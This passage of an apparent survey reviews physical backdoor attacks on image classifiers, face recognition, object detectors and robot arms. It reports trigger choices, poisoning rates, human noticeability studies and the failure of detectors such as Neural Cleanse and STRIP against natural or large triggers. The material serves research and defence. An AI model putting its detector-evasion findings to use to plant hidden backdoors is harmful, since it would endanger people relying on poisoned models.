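At the same poisoning rate, success on real photographs was about 30 percentage points lower than on edited pictures. The attack failed on about four in ten real photographs, so it is much less dependable than one would expect from the results on edited pictures. Its success rate was still far above chance, and *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* calls it remarkably high. Poisoning more pictures closed part of the gap.

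A test on face verification, in which a model judges whether two pictures show the same person, compares fixed and varied triggers more closely. The researchers poisoned 1% of a dataset of about 500,000 photographs. In one attack they blended a picture of green glasses into the faces, and in another the editing model drew green glasses to suit each face. On edited test pictures, the blended version succeeded 91.3% of the time and the drawn version 91.1%. When participants wore real green glasses, the rates fell to 63.3% for the blended version and 80.5% for the drawn version.

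Both attacks used the same kind of object, so the training pictures probably caused the difference. The drawn glasses varied from face to face, which would help a model respond to real ones. Blending may also have made the other glasses fainter, so variation isn't the only possible cause. A chessboard patch also became less effective, dropping from 84.8% on edited pictures to 68.8% when participants wore a printed copy on their faces.

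The paper also tested an object detector, again with 100 photographs. A real lemon or beach ball made other objects disappear from the detector's output at least 97% of the time. Attempts to make the detector label those objects as aeroplanes succeeded between 70% and 80% of the time. So the type of error the attacker wants can matter as much as the choice of object.

These results weaken the case for small triggers. The paper argues that an attacker doesn't need to make an object small to hide it if it looks natural in the scene, and that a larger object survives blur and compression better. Printing the pictures and photographing the prints had a similar effect. After this step, a standard patch's success rate on the dog pictures fell from 99.6% to zero, while the red flower's was 97.6%.

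### A mug at any position

*DETOUR* similarly argues, for object detectors, that cameras capture faint or tiny triggers poorly and that an attacker often can't control where an object appears in the picture. The researchers photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at random sizes and positions.

The researchers then tested the mug at a grid of positions across each image. When the goal was to label every object as a person, the average success rate was 82.6% for the mug and 4.5% for the fixed corner patch. Across six attack goals, the averages were 91.4% for the mug and 20.5% for the patch. The mug and the patch were the same size, so the mug's advantage came from varied training and the choice of pattern.

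The variation required poisoning 30% of the training images for some goals and 70% for others. It also required the attacker to control the whole training process, as someone who publishes a finished model does.

The paper presents the attack as practical for real-world detectors, but its test images contained pasted pictures of the mug rather than a real mug filmed by a camera connected to the detector. The experiment shows that the model can handle new positions, sizes and angles, but it did not test real changes in light and shadow, or objects that partly hide the mug. The results with flowers and strawberries suggest that the attack would succeed less often with a real mug.

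### Robots and driving systems

A robot that learns from examples can also learn a backdoor, which causes a wrong movement instead of a wrong label. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested this on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. Each arm learned from recordings of a person steering it by remote control. The researchers altered five recordings, a tenth of the total, to pair a common workshop object in the camera's view with a mistake. In one task, sorting screws by colour, the mistake was dropping the black screw while lifting it. In the other, collecting items on a tray, it was dropping a reel of solder wire.

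| Robot and task | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting items | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6, collecting items | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, a strong result for a trial with real machines, but each individual figure comes from only ten runs. A result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%. The trigger stood at the edge of a fixed workspace under an overhead camera, so distance and angle varied much less than they would in a street or an office. Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether other workshop objects set off the backdoor. Activation by other objects was a serious weakness of the bandana trigger.

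Those arms learned from images alone, but other recent work attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three such attacks in a simulation where the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. A white patch makes the robot move away from the groceries. When a box is placed in the scene, the robot picks it up instead. A trigger that includes a red dot makes the robot open its gripper too early. The patch and the dot resemble the compact triggers of early image attacks, while the box is an object the robot can handle.

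Two other papers use real robots. *FlowHijack* (2026) demonstrates its attack in simulation and on a Franka robot arm. It describes earlier visual triggers as conspicuous and instead uses objects that fit the surroundings, or a particular state of an object already there. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which proposes a defence, poisoned 30% of the training examples for a desktop robot with two arms. Its triggers were a red bottle cap, a circular block and a picture of a checkerboard. These compact triggers had no fixed position, because the researchers put them at random places in the camera's view.

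A 2022 attack on lane detection used traffic cones as triggers. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), the attackers poisoned the training data with edited images, and real cones then set off the backdoor on the road. Cones are an obvious choice because they are brightly coloured, have a standard shape and belong on a road, although their size in the picture changes constantly as the car approaches. The paper also describes another attack from 2022 that used shop-bought T-shirts as triggers for object detectors.

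### Trigger objects in public photo collections

Researchers can study physical triggers without staging photographs, because many existing pictures show two objects together. If someone relabelled every picture of a guitar player in jeans as "horse", for example, jeans could become a trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* reports a search for such pairs of objects in ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images, and Open Images, which has 1.7 million.

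Wenger and colleagues counted how often each pair of objects appeared in the same picture. A good trigger candidate appears often and alongside many different objects. Those other objects should seldom appear with one another, or the model might link the target label to one of them instead of the trigger. They kept only candidates with at least five usable classes, each with at least 200 clean pictures and 50 that showed the trigger. They also excluded people and body parts, which appear in so many photographs that they would set off the backdoor by accident.

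Many candidates remained, including jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences. Most of these are neither small nor static. A fence can fill the background, and jeans vary in shape and colour from picture to picture.

The researchers then relabelled the relevant pictures and trained models on about ten classes at a time, with a poisoning rate of around 20%. These are the averages for three triggers from each collection:

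| Collection | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 58% |

Ordinary objects in uncontrolled photographs can work as triggers, but much less reliably than stickers or sunglasses on faces. The attacks also reduce clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points, which Wenger and colleagues call a small decrease, although it is larger than the losses in most digital attacks. Part of the difficulty is that the pictures vary so much. The method assumes that different examples of an object look fairly alike, which is truer of wheels than of chairs.

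In the original ImageNet and Open Images collections, pictures of guitars with jeans carry correct labels, and models trained on those labels never classified a test picture as the attacker's target. The objects become triggers only after someone changes the labels, so the study doesn't show that either collection contains a backdoor. An attacker can use the collections' ready-made photographs, which removes much of the work of a physical attack.

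### Evidence from models in use

In all these trials, researchers planted the backdoors in models they had prepared for the purpose. None of these works documents an attacker planting a physical backdoor in a system that people relied on. The trials show that such an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts one.

A lack of documented cases would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The owner of a backdoored model would probably treat a single wrong answer as an ordinary error. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to find the trigger or the poisoned pictures, and a company that found them might not disclose it. Wenger and colleagues found that four existing defences mostly failed against their physical triggers. Still, a lack of cases doesn't support the claim that physical backdoors are already a common danger.

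Models that nobody has attacked can also behave as if they had a backdoor, which makes real cases harder to identify. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet. Guided by 20 published types of attack, they found 315 patterns that had the same effect as a planted trigger. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

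In work by Khaddaj and colleagues, a tennis ball pushed an untampered model towards one class. So an investigator who found that a downloaded model reacted strangely to some object would still have to show that someone had put the reaction there on purpose.

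## Whether people notice the trigger

Attackers are supposed to keep triggers small so that people don't notice them. Whether that works depends on which of at least three kinds of observer is looking, because each sees something different.

A reviewer who checks the training images before training may go through thousands of files and sees each image with its label. A small patch can escape a quick look, but a wrong label may still expose the image. A static trigger is also a risk for the attacker, because the reviewer sees the same square or pair of glasses repeatedly in one class.

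A bystander sees a physical trigger at its actual size, however small it appears in the image. A sticky note on a sign may fill only a few pixels in a photograph taken from across the street, but someone standing beside the sign sees a note several centimetres wide. If the attacker edits the image file instead, the bystander sees nothing unusual.

Someone who inspects a picture after the model has given a strange answer has time to search for its cause. A compact trigger can make the search easier, because heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model tend to single out the patch. Nguyen and Tran (2021) note in *WaNet* that such maps easily expose patch triggers. The maps for their own trigger, a slight warp of the whole image, looked like those of an untampered model.

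One observer may overlook a trigger that another catches. The yellow note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign was small, but an inspector would see it at once. A driver might see it too but not find it suspicious. Glasses cover much more of a face picture, yet few bystanders would question them. A reviewer might question them after finding identical glasses in dozens of pictures of one person.

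### Glasses designed to look ordinary

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, set out the aim of an inconspicuous physical attack a year before the first papers on image backdoors. They computed a colour pattern for glasses that made an unmodified face recognition network misidentify the wearer. They wanted neither a person at the scene nor a person watching the camera feed to notice the attack. The change could be too subtle to see, or visible but natural-looking.

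"Accessorize to a Crime" found that subtle changes were impractical for a real attack. Changing the pixels across a whole face by an average of 1.7 fooled the network every time, and the researchers thought people would probably not see the difference. But printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by an average of 22.9, which would swamp such a faint change. A printed pattern has to be much stronger, and therefore visible, so they put it on glasses frames, where people expect to see colour.

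The glasses frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, roughly the same as ordinary frames and more than seven times the share that a 3 by 3 square covers in a CIFAR-10 image. The frames were compact, but they were inconspicuous mainly because people often wear glasses.

Frames of this size failed completely for one of the three wearers in one test. Frames that covered 10% of the image worked on 80% of his pictures. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that these frames were more conspicuous but did not measure by how much. They wrote that only studies with people could measure inconspicuousness properly, and left such studies for later work.

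*Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposes a rival attack, describes the printed glasses as conspicuous enough to arouse suspicion. It makes the same objection to stickers on a face.

The glasses group later ran its own study, reported in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018). In it, 301 participants in the United States were told that the researchers were developing an algorithm for designing glasses. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order, and labelled each one as real or computer-generated. The newer attack designs came from a neural network trained on pictures of real glasses.

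| Glasses | Share that participants marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Newer attack, for edited images | 49% |
| Newer attack, for printed glasses | 45% |
| 2016 attack, for edited images | 31% |
| 2016 attack, for printed glasses | 34% |

The glasses differed only in colour, so size can't explain the differences in score. Even the real designs scored only 61%, partly because the pictures were not photorealistic.

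The participants were also judging designs, and a bystander may find someone's glasses ugly or odd without suspecting an attack. Still, the low scores for the 2016 glasses suggest that an everyday object stands out more when it carries a strange pattern.

The patterns in this study had to exploit weaknesses the network already had, and the ones meant to work for many wearers looked less real than those made for one person (38% against 52%). A backdoor attacker has the advantage of being able to use an ordinary pair of glasses from a shop, so the figure for real designs is the most relevant one.

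### A human inspection test with traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people notice backdoor triggers. They took 25 pictures of German traffic signs and made five copies of each, adding a different kind of trigger to each copy. For each kind, they mixed the 25 triggered copies with the 25 originals and asked 40 people which pictures were genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per trigger. The participants first learned how the attack worked and what to look for.

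| Trigger | Triggered images taken for genuine | Genuine images taken for triggered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended overlay | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

People who knew what to look for caught more than nine in ten patches. They missed the patch somewhat more often than the overlay, the stripes or the reflection, which all spread over the image. Part of the patch's slight advantage may come from how readily people answered "triggered", since they also rejected more genuine pictures with overlays and reflections. Across all answers, the patch and the reflection caused about the same number of mistakes.

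The warp was by far the hardest trigger to spot, although it covers the whole image. It adds no new object or texture. In this test, the kind of change mattered more than the area it covered.

Even so, the results do not support the paper's description of the warp as imperceptible. Participants caught 61.4% of the warped signs, some of which had a circle that was not quite round or an edge that curved slightly. Nguyen and Tran compare the 38.6% they missed with the 50% expected from guessing. But someone guessing would also reject half of the genuine pictures, whereas the participants rejected only 17.4% of them and were right 72% of the time overall.

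The test was probably easier than reviewing a real dataset. Half of the pictures had a trigger, whereas a reviewer might see one poisoned picture among hundreds and would not know what the trigger looked like. The set also included the original of every triggered sign, so participants could compare the two. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* points out that people can't make this comparison in a real attack. Reviewers would probably miss more triggers of every kind, but the test can't show how many more or whether the ranking would change.

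The study also provides little evidence about whether bystanders would notice a trigger, because the researchers edited the triggers into image files. Abbasi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which making a trigger less visible often makes it more likely to fail in physical use.

The evidence on whether warps still work after being photographed is mixed. When Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped pictures on a screen with a phone, the attack still succeeded on 96% of them. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* reports that printing and photographing dog pictures cut the warp's success from 99.6% to 76.2%, and that the model then labelled only a third of the clean pictures correctly. The same process cut the success of a faint sample-specific trigger from 99.4% to zero.

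### A survey about an umbrella

*FlyTrap* (2025) surveyed people about a large umbrella used to attack drones that follow a person by camera. When the attacker opens the umbrella, its computed pattern makes the drone come too close. This is not a backdoor, because nobody has tampered with the drone's model, but the attacker also needs to avoid suspicion.

The researchers surveyed 200 people, chosen to reflect a broad range of the US population. Of these, 78.6% did not find it abnormal to use an umbrella on a day without rain. About 13% found the attack pattern eye-catching, which ranked it third among the umbrellas in the survey. Only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious, while 26.7% said none of the umbrellas was suspicious.

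An open umbrella is far larger than a sticker, so a physical trigger does not have to be small to avoid suspicion. More people found the pattern eye-catching than suspicious, which suggests that people can notice an object without thinking anything is wrong. But these respondents had been asked to think about umbrellas. A security guard who knew about such attacks, or someone who saw the umbrella pointed at a drone, might judge the pattern differently.

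The three studies leave the main claim about size largely untested, because none compared how often people noticed a small trigger with how often they noticed a larger version of it. For a physical backdoor, the most relevant experiment would be to put stickers of several sizes on real signs and then ask passers-by what they had seen.

### What image hashes measure

Studies with people take time, so some researchers calculate a score instead. Sarkar and colleagues compared each triggered picture with its original using two kinds of 64-bit image hash. Image hashes are short codes that should be similar for similar pictures, so computers use them to find near-duplicates.

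Both methods first turn the picture grey and shrink it. The perceptual hash then describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to finer detail. The difference hash shrinks the picture to 9 by 8 pixels and compares each pixel with its neighbour in the same row. With eight comparisons in each of eight rows, this gives 64 bits. If *d* bits differ between two pictures, their similarity is

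1 − d/64.

The face filters came from a phone app that can make people look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. For comparison, Sarkar and colleagues also scored pairs of different pictures from the same class, and purple sunglasses, which earlier work had treated as a stealthy trigger.

| Change to the picture | Share of image changed | Perceptual hash similarity | Difference hash similarity |
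|---|---|---|---|
| Purple sunglasses | not reported | 84.37% | 92.18% |
| Old-age filter | 88.37% | 93.75% | 92.18% |
| Young-age filter | 78.72% | 96.87% | 93.75% |
| Makeup filter | 79.92% | 96.87% | 95.31% |
| Smile filter | 77.73% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| Different picture, same class | not applicable | 53.12% | 45.31% |

The filters changed most of the pixels but scored at least as high as the sunglasses on both hashes. This is good evidence that the number of changed pixels poorly predicts how different a picture looks overall. A filter that slightly smooths the skin can change nearly every pixel on a face while preserving its outline and shading.

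The differences between the scores are smaller than they look. On the perceptual hash, the sunglasses changed 10 bits and the filters changed between two and four. On the difference hash, the sunglasses changed five bits and the filters between three and five. Two unrelated codes would agree on about half of their bits by chance, so a score near 50% means no similarity. Each score may come from a single pair of pictures, because every score in the table matches a whole number of bits, which an average over many pictures would rarely do.

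Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the filters are "perceptually inconspicuous", but a hash can't establish that. It leaves out colour, such as the purple of the sunglasses, and small details, which a person might notice in a patch.

A person could easily see the standard white square, but it may barely change the similarity score. On a 32 by 32 image, each pixel of the shrunken 9 by 8 picture covers an area about 3.6 pixels wide and 4 pixels high, so a 3 by 3 square in the corner fits inside one such area. If the shrinking step averages the pixels in each area, the square can affect only one of the 64 comparisons, because a corner pixel has only one neighbour in its row. The similarity would then be at least 98.4%, higher than for any of the face filters.

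Computing a hash score also requires the original picture. Someone who sees only the filtered version can't tell how much it has changed and can judge only whether the face looks natural. The hash score is the same whoever is looking, but a friend might notice that the person suddenly looks twenty years older, while a stranger would have no reason to doubt the picture.

Another substitute is the researchers' own ratings of the triggers. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored examples of real graffiti on traffic signs for qualities such as how common they were and how much they interfered with reading the sign. They used the scores to choose a trigger that would pass for ordinary graffiti. Unlike a hash, these ratings take account of what people expect to see on a street, but they reflect the researchers' own idea of what looks ordinary.

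### Stickers that someone may remove

A physical trigger may have to stay in place for hours or days before the attacker needs it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FRBAT* that this is a basic weakness of visible triggers. Their example is a bomb sticker on a road sign, which a passer-by could notice and remove before the target vehicle arrives. A bystander who glances at the sign may miss the sticker, but over several days many people will see it, and the attack fails if any of them peels it off.

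The argument is plausible, but Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram and example pictures and don't study how long stickers last on signs. Many real signs carry stickers and graffiti that nobody has removed.

A smaller sticker might last longer, but it can also make the attack less successful. Wu and colleagues tested faint, irregular shapes of different sizes on pictures of traffic signs. Reducing the shape from 5% to 1% of the area cut the attack's success rate from 94.5% to 53.1% on German signs and from 95.3% to 5.6% on Belgian ones. On Chinese signs it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. The shapes were mostly transparent, so shrinking a solid sticker might reduce the success rate less.

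The argument also applies mainly to triggers that the attacker leaves behind. Wu and colleagues include glasses among the visible triggers with this weakness, but an attacker can put glasses on just before reaching the camera and remove them afterwards. The umbrella in *FlyTrap* stays folded until the attacker needs it. Some recent attacks also use triggers that stay hidden until use.

Other researchers reply that a visible trigger is safe for the attacker if nobody has a reason to remove it, as with the flowers in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*. *FlowHijack* suggests an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer at a desk as a trigger for a robot. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), which proposes a way to find such triggers, assumes that sunglasses and hats don't make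 people suspicious.

The umbrella survey gives this reply some support, but someone may still remove an ordinary trigger without suspecting an attack, for example by closing the drawer or washing the cup. Researchers also disagree about which objects count as ordinary. Yuan and colleagues rate traffic cones as poor at avoiding notice, whereas Wu and colleagues call them common and inconspicuous, though they object that cones stay visible before the attack. People would probably react very differently to a cone beside roadworks and a cone of the same size alone in the middle of a lane.

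## Tests of detectors that expect a small, localized, static trigger

People miss some triggers, and a user who downloads a finished model never sees the poisoned pictures. That user can instead run software that searches the model for a backdoor. There are too many possible triggers to try them all, so the designers of these detectors have to make assumptions about the attacker's trigger. Many assumed it would have the traits that early triggers shared. The shrink-and-pad defence, for example, works only if the backdoor depends on a trigger staying in one place.

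### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

The best-known detector of this kind is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. They reasoned that making a model give the same wrong label to pictures of many different things normally requires changing a lot of pixels. If the model has a backdoor for that label, stamping the trigger on the pictures is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger.

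The detector needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. It takes one class and treats it as a possible target label. It then stamps a pattern t onto the clean pictures through a mask m, as in the stamping formula, and keeps adjusting both to minimize

classification error + λ × (sum of the mask entries).

The error is low when the model assigns the stamped pictures to the class under test. The second term penalizes large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the stamped pictures to that class. Mask values between 0 and 1 let the search shrink the mask gradually instead of switching whole pixels on or off.

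After repeating the search for every class, the detector has one mask per class. It compares their sizes with an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

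Suppose a model has ten classes, and nine of the masks have sizes 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65, while the tenth has size 12. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 2. The tenth mask is 48.5 below the median, so its index is 48.5 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 16.4, and the detector flags the class. If the tenth mask had size 57 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would be about 1.2.

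In this example, the detector would flag a mask of size 54, although it is only about a tenth smaller than the median. The index measures only how unusual a mask's size is compared with the others. The detector can therefore find a large trigger if the clean classes need even larger masks, and it can flag a clean class if the other masks are close in size.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. In a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the detector also flagged 23 clean classes. If mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 in this model, should fall below the threshold by chance, so false alarms of this kind are a normal result of testing many classes.

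### Which traits the search depends on

The search depends on the trigger being small, both in the penalty on the mask and in the final comparison of mask sizes. It also depends on the trigger staying the same across images, because a single mask and pattern must work on nearly all of them.

It is less clear whether Neural Cleanse relies on triggers being compact. Its penalty adds up the mask entries regardless of position, so nine scattered pixels receive the same penalty as a 3 by 3 square. However, Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, write that Neural Cleanse assumes a small and contiguous pattern, and Sarkar and colleagues similarly describe its triggers as confined to one area.

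Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger sends pictures of every class to the same label. For backdoors that affect only one class, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of classes separately. This worked in their test on one MNIST model, but it multiplies the number of searches.

The mask that the search finds can be much smaller than the trigger that the attacker planted:

| Model | Size of planted trigger, in pixels | Size of reconstructed mask |
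|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger computed by the attacker | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger computed by the attacker | 3,598 | 574 |

In the last two models, the reconstructed pattern differed from the planted trigger in appearance and position but still set off the backdoor. The attackers had computed the planted triggers to excite particular neurons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the models respond to a wider range of patterns. A backdoor planted with a large trigger can therefore also respond to a smaller pattern that the detector can find.

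### The case for assuming small triggers

Wang and colleagues assumed that triggers would be small because people see large ones more easily and an attacker would avoid obvious changes to a picture. They acknowledged that someone might find a way to make a large trigger inconspicuous. Studies of whether people notice triggers such as glasses and warped traffic signs suggest that this caution was justified.

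They tested how large a trigger the detector could handle. On traffic signs, they enlarged a white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, or from 1.6% to 25% of the image. Once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its reconstructed mask was no longer unusually small. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on the YouTube faces. (Sarkar and colleagues attribute the 39% to MNIST by mistake.)

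These limits are far above the roughly 1% that a standard patch covers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the number of classes. A model that distinguishes 1,283 people requires a larger change before it mistakes everyone for the same person, so a fairly large trigger still stands out. With ten digits, the clean masks are smaller, so a trigger must also be smaller to stand out.

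This test used only static white squares as triggers, so the limits apply to size alone. *FaceHack* reports in a note that the developers of ABS, another detector, found that Neural Cleanse performed poorly on triggers covering more than 6% of the image. They tested ABS only on triggers of up to 25%, a limit they took from a US government research programme, so the assumption of a small trigger affected the tests as well as the detectors.

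### Sunglasses and a sticky note

Veldanda and Garg compared several defences on the same set of backdoored models. The triggers included sunglasses on a face, lipstick, a Post-it note on a traffic sign, and a colour filter over a whole picture of a sign.

Veldanda and Garg measured whether Neural Cleanse could repair the model. After reconstructing a trigger, the defence stamps it on clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and retrains the model on them. They counted the repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20%. They also tested STRIP, which checks each incoming picture by blending it with other pictures. If the model's prediction hardly changes, STRIP flags the picture as containing a trigger.

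| Trigger | Attack success before repair | After Neural Cleanse | Triggered pictures that STRIP missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note on a sign | 99.8% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Colour filter on a sign | 90.1% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
| Lipstick | 91.5% | 28.4%, given the target label | 18.4% |
| Sunglasses | 99.98% | 38.1%, given the target label | 10.3% |

Neural Cleanse did best on the Post-it note, as expected from its assumptions. It did worst on the sunglasses, even though Veldanda and Garg gave it the attacker's target label. The patterns it reconstructed had the wrong size, shape and colour. The repair still reduced the attack's success by more than half, so the patterns were related to the trigger in some way.

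STRIP gave the opposite result, catching about nine in ten pictures with sunglasses and none with the Post-it note. A small trigger is therefore not the easiest case for every detector. However, both of STRIP's failures in the table were on traffic signs and both of its successes were on faces, so the type of picture may have mattered as much as the trigger.

### Four defences against real objects

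Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on their face recognition models, using the six physical triggers that had worked well. Three of the researchers had helped develop Neural Cleanse, one of the four defences, so unfamiliarity with the software is unlikely to explain a poor result.

Besides Neural Cleanse and STRIP, the tests covered two methods that look for poisoned pictures in the training data. Activation Clustering groups pictures by the neurons they activate, and Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in similar internal activity. Both methods assume that poisoned pictures produce different activity inside the model than clean ones do, but neither requires a trigger of a particular size.

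| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models detected | Spectral Signatures: poisoned pictures found | Activation Clustering: poisoned pictures found | STRIP: triggered pictures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
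| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

The test used one backdoored model for each combination of trigger object and the ten target labels, and Neural Cleanse detected ten of the 60 models. Object size doesn't explain which models it detected, because it did best on the small dots but missed every model triggered by tattoos, which are also small.

The other methods found some poisoned pictures but were of little use. Activation Clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures. Removing everything that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

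Wenger and colleagues think that real objects resemble things the model has already learned from clean pictures. In support, they found that clean and triggered pictures activated many of the same neurons, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. For STRIP, they give the simpler explanation that blending two pictures makes a real object hard to see but leaves a bright digital pattern visible.

STRIP caught 41% of pictures with real sunglasses in this test, compared with about 90% in the previous test by Veldanda and Garg, even though this test allowed slightly more false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and datasets, which could have contributed to the gap.

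Wenger and colleagues did not report how the defences performed on digital patches in these models, so part of the failure could come from the models themselves. The models had only ten classes, which gives Neural Cleanse few masks to compare, and a quarter of their training pictures carried the trigger.

### Face filters and expressions

Sarkar and colleagues tested defences against backdoors triggered by face filters and facial expressions, which are not small, localized or static. For the four filters, they trained a network from scratch to recognize ten celebrities and planted a backdoor that made it mistake one particular person for another when a filter was present.

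The tests of the four natural expressions used an adapted version of an existing network, with a planted backdoor that worked for every person in the dataset. For each type of trigger, the table shows results at the higher of two poisoning rates, which was 15% for filters and 50% for expressions.

| Trigger | Attack success | Neural Cleanse named the right class | STRIP: triggered pictures found | Activation Clustering: triggered pictures found |
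|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 85% | no | 0% | 0% |
| Young-age filter | 94.7% | no | 0% | 10% |
| Makeup filter | 68.4% | no | 0% | 0% |
| Smile filter | 89.5% | no | 0% | 68% |
| Natural smile | 90% | no | 0% | 0% |
| Arched eyebrows | 70% | yes | 20% | 10% |
| Narrowed eyes | 60% | no | 20% | 10% |
| Slightly open mouth | 80% | no | 30% | 60% |

At the lower poisoning rates, 10% and 33%, the filters succeeded 58% to 82% of the time and the expressions 30% to 70%. These triggers are much less reliable than a patch and need far more poisoned data.

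The researchers tested each expression on only ten triggered pictures, so one picture changes the result by ten percentage points. A smile that works on nine of the ten pictures could have a true success rate from about 56% to almost 100%. The detection rates are just as uncertain. The filter results probably come from small tests as well, since 94.7%, 89.5% and 68.4% match 18, 17 and 13 out of 19.

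Neural Cleanse identified the right class for one model out of eight, which is about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve (0.8 on average). But the four filter backdoors affected only one class of picture, and the standard version of Neural Cleanse doesn't search for backdoors of that kind, so its failure on them is little evidence that the filters were too large or too varied to detect. The four expression backdoors are the fairer test, and it failed on three of them.

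STRIP has the same problem with filters because it also relies on the trigger overriding any picture. Sarkar and colleagues set it to reject 1% of clean pictures, while the other two studies used 3% and 5%. The lower setting would reduce its detection rate.

The researchers concluded that no defence handled all their triggers while keeping the model accurate, but their figures show some partial successes. NNoculation, which retrains the model on a mix of clean and noisy pictures, reduced the success rate of the narrowed-eyes trigger to 20%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 92% and 95%. The researchers counted this as a failure because the method was supposed to bring the success rate below 10%, a difference of about one picture in this test. For the old-age filter, retraining at one noise level stopped the attack completely, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 61%.

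### Searching for several kinds of trigger

Later designers tried to build detectors that don't assume a small, localized, static trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues identified the assumption of a static pattern as the main weakness of earlier searches, which miss triggers that change a picture's style.

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, give the detector a list of trigger types, such as patches, whole-image overlays and warps. For each type, the detector searches the possible settings for a trigger with a high attack success rate. The settings for a patch are its location, size, shape and pattern, and the settings for a warp are a grid of numbers that control how the image bends.

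Searching for a trigger by its success rate is hard, because a small improvement to a candidate often changes none of the model's answers. The detector therefore uses a smooth substitute, calculated from the labels' scores. For each picture, it subtracts the highest score of any other label from the target label's score and converts the difference to a value between 0 and 1. It then averages these values over the pictures. This average rises as a trigger gets closer to success, even if no answers change.

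The search starts from a random trigger and makes one random change at a time. It keeps every improvement, but sometimes, especially early on, it also keeps a change that makes the trigger worse, so that it is less likely to get stuck. It needs only the model's outputs and a few clean images. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it tests each class separately, so the target class doesn't have to stand out from the rest.

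Popovic and colleagues compared detectors on backdoors that send every picture to one label. These are the shares of backdoored models that two of them found, with false alarms of at most 5%:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: patch | Neural Cleanse: overlay | Neural Cleanse: filter | DeBackdoor: patch | DeBackdoor: overlay | DeBackdoor: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 70% | 13% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
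| German traffic signs | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Part of ImageNet | 75% | 68% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 83% | 90% | 32% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

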